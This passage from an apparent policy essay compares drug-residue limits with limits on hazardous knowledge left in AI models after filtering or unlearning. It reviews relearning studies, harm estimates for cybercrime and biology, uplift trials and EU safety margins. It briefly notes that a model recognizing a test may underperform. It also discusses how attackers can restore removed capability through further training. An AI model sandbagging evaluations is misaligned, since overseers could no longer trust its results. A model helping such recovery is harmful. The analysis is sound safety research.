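An unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the medical loss of the largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These are penalties of 99.99% and 97%, so the document filter did about as well here as the filters did in the Wikipedia experiment. The 1/7,000 figure is probably rough. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the smallest model in the study, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute, so estimating the loss at 1/7,000 requires extending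 the curve well below the smallest model.

The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford added labeling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then loses more of its general ability and has to be larger to make up for it.

### What changes as models grow

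Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in all of these experiments that compared model sizes. Rathi and Radford found this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models with 50 million to 5 billion. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models trained on protein sequences instead of text, and found the same in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

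This is encouraging, but the effect is the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size, and that gap can widen while both improve. In the protein study, models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins and were scored on the correlation between prediction and experiment. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The largest filtered model was better at the task than the smallest one, even though it was further behind its unfiltered counterpart. A large model could therefore exceed a fixed limit on residual capability even though its filter was more effective by the usual measure.

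Maiwald and colleagues also found that some of the lost ability came back without any of the removed data. Further training on experimental results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between the largest filtered model and the original unfiltered one. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so it stayed ahead. The filtered model's partial recovery supports the warning by Barez and colleagues that a model may rebuild a capability from harmless material.

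The evidence on relearning is less consistent. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text to recover, relative to the amount they had originally trained on. At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering with placeholders still withstood 13 times as much relearning as RMU, but document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as much. Larger protein models needed a larger share of the training data to recover, but full recovery never cost more than about $80 in computing time.

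*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) compared several methods at four model sizes, again with medicine as the subject. It also tested a new method that combines filtering with unlearning during training. The method filters out the most medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one step in reverse on some of the removed text. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

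| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

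Suppression during training was the only method whose resistance rose steeply with model size, reaching 20 times that of document filtering alone. The damage was also fairly selective. In the largest model, loss rose by 4.09 on medical questions and by 0.59 on biology questions. The team used gentler suppression on that model than on the smaller ones, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

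All of these amounts are small. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, cancelled the effect of document filtering on the largest model, and the equivalent of about 20 novels cancelled even the effect of suppression. These results are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, or the 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment. The studies used different subjects, models and training text, and defined recovery differently. Learning to predict medical papers partly means learning how such papers are written, which probably takes much less text than learning enough biology to answer exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training well past recovery, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than those with document filtering alone, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. A developer who reports how much relearning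 a filter withstood therefore also has to say what counted as recovery.

None of these experiments comes close to the AI frontier of 2026. Their largest language models have 6.9 billion parameters, while open-weight models with about a trillion, nearly 150 times as many, have been available since 2025. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64% for the similar-sized Zephyr-7B before unlearning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a method related to SGTM to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but it targets unwanted behaviors and adds removable parts to models that have already been trained. Searches in early December 2026 found no larger published comparison of language models trained with and without hazardous knowledge.

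How well filtering removes a behavior may be a poor guide to how well it removes knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts, which few documents contain, to explain a laboratory technique, but can be rude or compliant without special knowledge.

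Larger models also learn more from each example, so the few documents that a filter misses could matter more. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective up to some model size and then less so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unknown whether more capable models will need more extensive filtering. Settling the question requires training large models from scratch, with and without the filter, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that such experiments are expensive and slow. Some leading developers already filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed their public statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what the developers had removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

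## Are there harm data from which a limit for models could be derived?

A toxicologist who sets a carryover limit starts from experiments in which animals received known doses of a drug and some fell ill. For a language model, the dose would be the hazardous capability that remains after removal. Researchers can measure this, with some difficulty, as a benchmark score, the amount of relearning that the removal withstands, or equivalent training compute. To derive a limit, they would also need to know how much harm follows from each amount.

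A model's knowledge harms nobody until someone uses it in an attack, and researchers can't run the attack to measure the harm. They have to estimate it with a formula, using crime figures, tests of models and trials with volunteers to fill in the terms.

### Attempts, success and damage

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference that the model makes, added up over all the kinds of attack that matter:

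harm due to AI = Σ (N × P × h with the model − N × P × h without it)

A model can raise any of the three terms by leading more people to try, helping more of them succeed, or making each success more harmful. Removing knowledge from a model should mainly lower P, and perhaps N as well if would-be attackers hear that the model is no use to them.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula to put the danger thresholds of different AI developers on a common scale. They add a multiplier, s, for the way the developer releases the model:

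harm under a given kind of release = s × harm with public access

Public access, for which s is 1, means that anyone can use the model over the internet but nobody can download it. The value of s is lower if the developer admits only vetted users. It can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, because people can copy the model, train it further and strip out its safeguards.

### Illustrative figures for cybercrime

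Cybercrime is the easier case because it happens all the time. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (The losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion, so even the starting point is uncertain.) They divide the total among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how many attempts a model would add to each and how often those would succeed.

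Ransomware is one example. Criminals lock up a large company's data and demand payment. The calculation has 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, at a cost of $4 million each, which makes $100 billion. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is then assumed to add 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed:

0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

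The 60% is one of the few measured numbers here. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year with public access. The table shows how this total changes with the kind of release.

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Range, if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
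|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

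The multiplier for vetted users varies so much because a state-backed group can pose as a legitimate customer far more easily than a petty criminal.

The carryover calculation works backward from an accepted harm to a permitted exposure, and the same can be done here. California's law on advanced AI counts an incident with more than $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. Since $1 billion is 1.5% of $67.9 billion, 1.5% of the exposure under public access could remain before the added harm exceeded $1 billion. The comparison is rough because the law refers to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

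Anterola and colleagues present these figures as an illustration of their method, and the numbers aren't reliable enough for anything more. They chose the multipliers and most of the other inputs themselves, and they fitted the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the total came to $500 billion. Where they had two ways of estimating the same quantity, the results were far apart. Multiplying the estimated success rates for each stage of an attack on a company network gives an overall success rate of 8.4%, while the simulation gives 60%. They also leave out the help AI gives defenders. If defenders' AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from phishing, simple malware and other low-skill crime, the total added harm would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

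Their firmest conclusion, that public access exceeds the $1 billion mark whatever the true cost of cybercrime, follows almost automatically from their assumptions. They assume that a model adds between 2% and 20% to the number of attempts. If cybercrime costs $500 billion, any increase above 0.2% exceeds $1 billion.

Setting a limit on residual capability requires knowing how the harm changes as the capability falls, and the calculation provides little information about this. The estimate is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because low-skill crime makes up most of the total and the assumed increase in it doesn't depend on the test. Removing all of the tested ability would therefore lower the estimate by only about a quarter.

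In the end, even the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber risk doesn't come from the harm figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the simulated attack at all, within a fixed computing budget. They justify this by the fact that no model before 2026 had managed it even once, and say that the threshold would stand if someone revised the dollar amounts. (To keep the verdict from hinging on one lucky run, they require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, however, a single success always puts it there.)

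### Why there is no figure for biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues give the same formula but no values for N or h, no expected number of casualties and no quantitative threshold. They put the base rate at effectively zero because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times. The few known cases also differ widely in who was responsible and what they did. A wrong estimate of ransomware losses can be corrected with the next year's crime figures, but there is no comparable record for testing an estimate of biological attacks. Experts can still give probabilities, and a well-run procedure can make those more careful.

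An attack also takes several steps that all have to succeed, so its probability of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability of completing a step, given success in the steps before it. Suppose a project had only two steps, one that needs information and succeeds half the time, and one that needs practical skill and succeeds one time in a hundred. P is then 0.5%. A model that made the informational step certain to succeed would raise P only to 1%, because 99% of attempts would still fail at the practical step.

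This is reassuring only up to a point. If a step can be completed in several ways, an attacker who fails at one can try another, and the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

where each r is the probability for one of the ways. The result is higher than for any single way, so a simple product understates the risk. Laboratory automation and biological design software may also be turning practical obstacles into informational ones. A model's score on a test of knowledge could therefore rise to the maximum with little change in the danger, and the danger could later jump, when some practical obstacle fell, with no change in the score.

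Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that could do for biology what the simulated network attack does for cyber risk. Such a test has to leave room for better models to score higher, more than one organization has to trust it, and it has to cover the whole task. They found none that meets all three conditions. The Virology Capabilities Test comes close. Several organizations use it, and although models long ago passed the experts' average of 22%, they are still well short of full marks: the model that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September describes, Claude Mythos 5.1, scored 58%. But the test covers only part of the task. An older set of long written questions has stopped distinguishing between models because they all do so well. (WMDP isn't among the candidates they considered. It would also fail the third condition, since it tests only knowledge.)

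According to Anterola and colleagues, the most relevant evidence comes from trials in which people attempt the whole task with a model's help. But the trials they found come from a single company and follow no common standard, and outsiders can't repeat them.

### Uplift trials as harm data

These trials are the closest equivalent to a toxicity study. Researchers give two groups the same task and access to the internet, but only one group also gets a model. The difference between their results is called uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

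Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and reported it in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Experts with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders scored the protocols and counted critical failures, any one of which would probably have made a protocol unworkable. The company decided beforehand that a mean score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important signal. The table includes Anthropic's results for two earlier models.

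| Model | Mean score with the model | Uplift over the control group | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 times | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 times | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

The trials are too small to show that the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 is a steady approach to the preset mark of 2. Anterola and colleagues note that the company reported no confidence intervals and that the differences may be noise. The ratios imply that the control group in the Opus 4.5 trial scored about 0.34, so the ratio would have reached 2 if the group with the model had averaged only 0.01 higher.

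The ratio also depends on how well people do without the model, since the same score with a model shows less uplift when the control group does better. Both groups had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group scored higher, about 0.34 compared with 0.27. Anthropic calls its marks highly conservative and warns that success in writing a protocol may correlate poorly with the ability to carry it out.

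Later results have been less regular. The next model, Opus 4.6, appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and people using it had more critical failures. Anterola and colleagues note that a model that recognizes a test may underperform in it, so the lower result might not reflect a loss of ability. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, and none of them produced a complete protocol. An average of 4.3 would be below the earlier mark of 4.5 if the company still used the same mark and scoring.

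By September 2026 the evidence had become harder to use as a measure of harm. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a small expert panel's ratings of the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, but no uplift ratio for biology. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. In chemistry, two experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. The company treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but not as a replacement for the rare experts who could develop new ones. Ratings like these can support such a judgment, but without a control group they don't show how much more likely anyone is to succeed.

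Two large trials from other groups do have control groups. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased Amazon model. Their 527 participants, who had little or no relevant training, wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either the model or an ordinary search engine. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The team decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one.

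Only the radiological plans met these conditions. Experts judged the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans to be at expert level or above, but found no material improvement over the chemical plans written without the model. A model can evidently give expert instruction without making its users much better than people with a search engine.

Gupta and colleagues then changed the model's training and its content filter, tested it again, and found that it no longer exceeded the marks. This is how an acceptance criterion ought to work. But the 10% is a judgment about how large a difference in ratings matters, and nobody has linked it to an amount of harm. Nobody carried out the plans either, so the experts' estimates of success are untested.

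In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of the novices had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

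So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates it saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Completion rates were also higher with models at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

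### The steps of toxicology, one by one

Toxicologists begin by choosing a critical effect, and published work on models offers several candidates. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology problems on a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This effect is much larger than the one Hong and colleagues saw in the laboratory, so a limit based on computer tasks would be stricter. However, the two results come from different tasks and measures, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against comparing such estimates directly.

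Researchers therefore have several effects to choose from and don't agree on which is critical or how large a disaster the limit should prevent. California's law counts an incident as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths, while some of the developers' thresholds refer to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The choice could easily matter as much as it did for the solvent N-methylpyrrolidone, whose limit fell 39-fold when ICH's experts based it on a different study.

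The next step is to find the highest dose without an observed effect. The trial by Hong and colleagues had too little power to show that the models of mid-2025 were such a dose, even though it found no significant effect on completion. The upper end of the interval, 2.62, is a better guide because it takes this uncertainty into account. Toxicologists similarly use the cautious end of the range around a benchmark dose. With all their knowledge intact, the models of that time probably made a novice no more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. A version with its hazardous knowledge removed would presumably have helped less. Newer models are more capable, though, and Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

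A single group of models also gives only one dose, and a dose-response curve needs several. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. This evidence is weak, because people who get stuck probably ask more questions. The dose here is also how much someone uses a model, not how much the model knows. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 come closer to a series of doses, but those models differ in reasoning ability as well as in knowledge. A limit on residual capability would need a comparison between versions of one model with different amounts of hazardous knowledge removed, and none of these trials made one.

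Toxicology's adjustment factors have counterparts for AI models, but these don't yet have values. The factor for differences between animals and people corresponds to one for differences between trial volunteers and real attackers. Toxicologists can derive theirs from body surface area, whereas Anthropic says that it isn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. The factor for short studies also has a counterpart, because the trials lasted days or weeks while an attacker might persist for years, but nobody has measured how uplift grows with time.

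The factor of 10 for differences between people is the hardest to apply to models. It protects patients who are more sensitive than average. With a model, the dangerous users are those who can do the most with its help, and they differ enormously. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone individuals would gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but a lack of practical skill would still limit them. Organized groups can pool their skills and equipment to act on the same information. States may gain least in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but even a modest gain by a state could matter more. A single ratio would hide these differences, because it is 2 both when a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million and when it raises an expert group's chance from 10% to 20%.

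Exposure is the last step, and published work does supply a formula for it, the release multiplier. Its values are still guesses, but researchers could replace them with measurements more readily than at any other step. A developer can test how often its identity checks let impostors through, how often users get around its safeguards, and how often thieves take over accounts. Anterola and colleagues list such data as the evidence their multipliers lack, and warn that some of it may not be public.

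### Where the comparison breaks down

The harm from a given amount of residual capability depends on what attackers do with it, which can change after the developer has set the limit. People who want to misuse a model look for the remaining capability, choose questions that bring it out, and may train the model further to enlarge it or supply the missing facts in a document. A dose of drug residue that was harmless in an earlier study doesn't become harmful in this way, because patients don't know the residue is there and swallow the same dose whatever they intend.

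Drug residue in a factory is also finite. It shrinks from batch to batch, and a larger batch dilutes it further. A model's residual capability isn't diluted when more people use it, because every user has access to all of it, and every copy of an open-weight model contains all of it. Exposure to a released model can keep growing. The multiplier of 2 for open weights is a guess at the size of this effect. Anterola and colleagues also point out that if models come to run attacks by themselves, the number of attempts may depend on computing power rather than on the number of criminals.

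The harms that people fear most from models are rare and very large, so nobody can derive a limit the way toxicologists do, by raising the dose until the animals fall ill and then working down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities behind them. The paper accepts this as a drawback of a precautionary approach.

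Expected harm is also an awkward measure for such events. One death every year and a million deaths once in a million years have the same expected harm, but few people would find them equally acceptable. The frequency of the rarer event is also far harder to estimate. If it were really once in a hundred thousand years, the expected harm would be ten times higher, and no record would be long enough to reveal the mistake. Other industries seem to set separate limits for harms of different sizes much more often than they use a single expected value, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

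### Toxicology has poor data too

A toxicologist could object to this comparison, because toxicology also sets limits where the data are poor, using defaults such as the threshold of toxicological concern. Safety regulators in other fields set limits even for very rare disasters. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

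The reply is right that missing data need not prevent a decision, but toxicologists base their defaults on the measured toxicity of many other chemicals. Aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a rare crash from the failure rates of parts, which they can test by the thousand. There is no comparable collection of AI models with known harms. One may eventually exist for cybercrime, because California and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents, and Anterola and colleagues expect such reports to improve their estimates. For biology, everyone hopes that there will never be such harms to record, and as long as there are none, a limit will have to rest on expert judgment and indirect evidence.

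Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers state how much risk they would accept and use that figure to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous. But they think risk estimates should inform but not determine such decisions until the estimates become more reliable. They also warn that a company whose product has to stay below a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Drug companies have a similar incentive, but an inspector can check the animal studies behind their limits.

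Toxicologists also treat missing data as a reason for caution, and use larger adjustment factors or, for some strong sensitizers, a separate facility. This part of the method would also apply to models even without any harm data, but it would lead to a stricter limit or to no acceptable limit, not to a number that anyone could call safe.

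## How strict should a limit on residual capability be?

Drug regulators have had to decide how much caution is enough, and they have far better data than anyone has for AI models. A permitted daily exposure already allows for differences between animals and people, unusually sensitive patients and gaps in the studies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) still tells manufacturers to keep their equipment cleaner than that figure requires.

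### Cleaning below a limit that is already safe

EMA settled its position in April 2018 in its final answers to questions about its guideline. PIC/S's *Questions and Answers on Implementation of Risk-Based Prevention of Cross-Contamination in Production* (2020) repeats these answers for medicines inspectors in other countries, and Australia's regulator, the TGA (2023), has adopted them.

According to these answers, a plant may use the health-based limit to justify its cleaning limit, but it shouldn't simply set the cleaning limit at that level. It should keep its past limits as alert limits, provided they give enough assurance that residue will stay below the health-based limit. The plant should investigate any result above an alert limit. Repeated results above it are unacceptable if they show that the cleaning is out of control.

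A plant therefore works with two limits. The European Medicines Agency's *Outcome of public consultation on Questions and Answers* (2018) describes the health-based limit as the acceptance limit, and the alert limit as a lower one that provides a margin of safety. In the invented factory from the section on toxicology, the health-based limit for product A was 100 µg per square centimetre, and the old 10 ppm rule gave 2 µg. If the factory had been meeting the old limit, a reading of 5 µg would not endanger patients, but the factory would still have to find out why its cleaning had got worse.

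The drug industry had objected to an earlier draft that asked for extra safety factors. EFPIA's *Submission of comments on Questions and answers* (2017), which gives the views of 15 companies in the European industry association, argues that the health-based limit already assumes the worst case. EFPIA also opposed an extra factor for uncertainty about the cleaning. It thought that the trials a plant must run to prove its cleaning works should account for any variation.

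The regulators replied that the two allowances cover different things. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of discussions at the workshop* (2017), they wanted a margin below the health-based limit to allow for variation in the cleaning and in the chemical tests, rather than another factor inside the limit itself.

The reply is correct. Suppose toxicologists knew for certain that 100 µg was safe and any more was unsafe. A cleaning process that left 90 µg on average, with a standard deviation of 10 µg, would still exceed the limit about 16% of the time if the results followed a bell curve. The adjustment factors for rats and sensitive patients don't account for this variation between cleanings. To exceed the limit only about once in 740 cleanings, the process would have to leave 70 µg on average, three standard deviations below the limit.

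The two sides also disagreed less than it seemed. EFPIA's proposed wording kept the sentence saying that plants should not set cleaning limits at the health-based limit, and it asked for "a high level of confidence" that actual residues would be lower. EMA dropped the extra safety factors from the final text and withdrew a separate answer on medicines for children, where the complaint about double counting was much stronger. EFPIA had pointed out that the usual factor of 10 for differences between people already covers children, who also swallow less of the contaminated medicine.

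Another company's complaint was that toxicology could only ever tighten a limit. Synthon, a Dutch manufacturer, called this "strange and undesired" in the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on Questions and answers* (2018). The final text softens the problem by turning the old limit into an alert, so that exceeding it leads to an investigation instead of automatic failure. (It also drops the draft's advice to derive limits for low-hazard drugs from one thousandth of a dose, which the agency had still favored in 2017.)

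Historical limits, however, can be too high to show that cleaning has got worse. In *Health-Based Exposure Limits*, Walsh, Altmann and colleagues (2018) give an example in which swabs after eight cleanings found an average of 85 parts per billion of organic carbon. From the variation between cleanings, they calculated that a result above 132 would suggest a problem. The lowest of the historical limits they calculated for six drugs was more than 25 times higher than that, so cleaning could get far worse without exceeding any of them. Walsh and colleagues would therefore base alert limits on what each plant's cleaning normally achieves, and use the health-based limit to judge whether patients are at risk.

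A single pass mark for a model combines two questions that the drug industry learned to separate. The first is how much capability would be dangerous. The second is how far below that level a test result must be before anyone can rely on it, given that benchmark scores vary by chance and any attempt to recover the removed capability is limited in strength.

### A safety margin with no number

The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has a rule of this kind. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models.

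Under Measure 4.1 of that chapter, a company has to define tiers for each major risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and applies a safety margin when it does so. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about

- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
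- the assessment itself, for example if evaluators failed to bring out everything the model can do, or if similar assessments have been wrong before;
- the safeguards, for example if people get around them or disable them.

All three matter for removed knowledge. A model becomes more capable after the assessment if a user gives it a document containing the missing facts. Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's remaining capability, as Che and colleagues showed with their tampering tests. Removal is itself a safeguard, and an attacker can disable it by training the model further.

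The last two kinds of uncertainty overlap, so the drug industry's complaint is partly valid here. If evaluators retrain an unlearned model and recover less knowledge than a real attacker would, that single mistake could be described either as weak elicitation or as overestimating the safeguard. A company that made a separate allowance for each would count the mistake twice.

The chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be, only that it must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Companies may also express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and the margin between two such words is hard to measure. But they must give details of their margins to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for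 going ahead would no longer hold.

The chapter is more specific about testing, and requires evaluators to be at least as good at eliciting capabilities as the people they expect to misuse the model. They must also test safeguards under attack, including attacks that train the model further. The more the company's decision depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. Meeting these requirements reduces the margin needed, because a test that reproduces more of an attacker's effort misses less. Toxicologists similarly divide by a smaller factor when a study has run for longer.

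### No worse than a model already on the market

The chapter also allows a comparison that needs no harm data. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous ability in question, although small gains in ability don't count if they add no material risk. Third, no other known difference would materially increase the risk. A company whose model qualifies can skip outside evaluation for that risk.

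This comparison is of limited use for removed knowledge, because it also covers general ability. A new model with hazardous biology filtered out could score lower than the reference model on biology and still not qualify, because it was much better at everything else. That seems sensible, since a more able model may be better at working out what was removed or using a document that contains it. The comparison would suit an unlearned version of the reference model, or a weaker model.

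The reference model can be one that never went through the full assessment, as long as it was on the market before the chapter came out and the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The chapter relies on a record of use, much as EMA does when it lets plants keep their old cleaning limits. But EMA requires the old limit to keep residue below a health-based limit, and models have no equivalent of that limit. A record without incidents is also weaker evidence about rare disasters than about everyday harms.

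Benchmark scores also add some uncertainty. On the 868 corrected biology questions, two equally knowledgeable models that score about 34% could easily differ by 4 points by chance, if their mistakes were independent. A small benchmark would make it easy to find no difference between two models that were not equally safe. The chapter calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors and gaps in what the company knows about the reference model, but again gives no number.

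Some companies use a much looser comparison. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, their safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The argument is that one more such model adds little risk. That may be true of each release on its own, but this approach lets the least careful company set the standard for the others. The chapter, by contrast, requires a reference model with acceptable risks.

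### What enforcement has shown so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate them, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked the providers of the most advanced models additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A brief search in early December 2026 found no public account of the office accepting or rejecting a company's safety margin.

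Outside observers doubt that the office can easily compare margins. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that companies decide for themselves when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Because companies don't have to disclose that these are choices, she proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

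Both criticisms apply to removed knowledge. One company might stop after 100 steps of retraining and another after 10,000, and each could report that the knowledge had not come back. Companies' safety frameworks also matter more than when they were purely voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies to account.

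### How wide should the margin be?

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue for wide margins. They recommend that thresholds include "adequate margins of safety" for uncertainty in both the risk estimates and the safeguards. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, and would err on the side of safety while data are scarce, because they think governments and companies should prevent intolerable harm rather than add safeguards after it happens.

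Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, start from a stated level of acceptable risk and use it to help choose the capability threshold. This lets outsiders see how much risk the developer has decided to tolerate. Raman and colleagues reply that risk estimates for rare or new disasters depend on debatable assumptions, so they may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. They also concede that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. The two positions are compatible, since Koessler and colleagues also don't want developers to set the threshold from uncertain estimates alone, and a developer who knows the range can choose the cautious end.

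The illustrative cybercrime figures in the previous section show how much that choice matters. The central estimate implied that 1.5% of the exposure under public access could remain before the added harm passed $1 billion a year. Across the range of estimates for the total cost of cybercrime, that limit varies from 0.7% to 7.4%. A cautious regulator would choose 0.7%, about half the central figure and a tenth of the most lenient one. This range reflects uncertainty in only one of many inputs.

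Being cautious about every input at once can produce an enormous margin. Suppose a developer wants to cover each of the Code of Practice's three kinds of uncertainty with 95% confidence, and each would need a tenfold margin by itself. Multiplying them gives

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

If the three errors are independent, however, they will rarely all be large together. With errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the margin that gives 95% confidence overall is

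10^√3 ≈ 54

A margin of 1,000 would give about 99.8% confidence instead. This is a better version of the industry's objection because it applies even when no uncertainty has been counted twice. Someone may well want that much confidence against a disaster, but they should choose it deliberately rather than end up with it by multiplying factors together.

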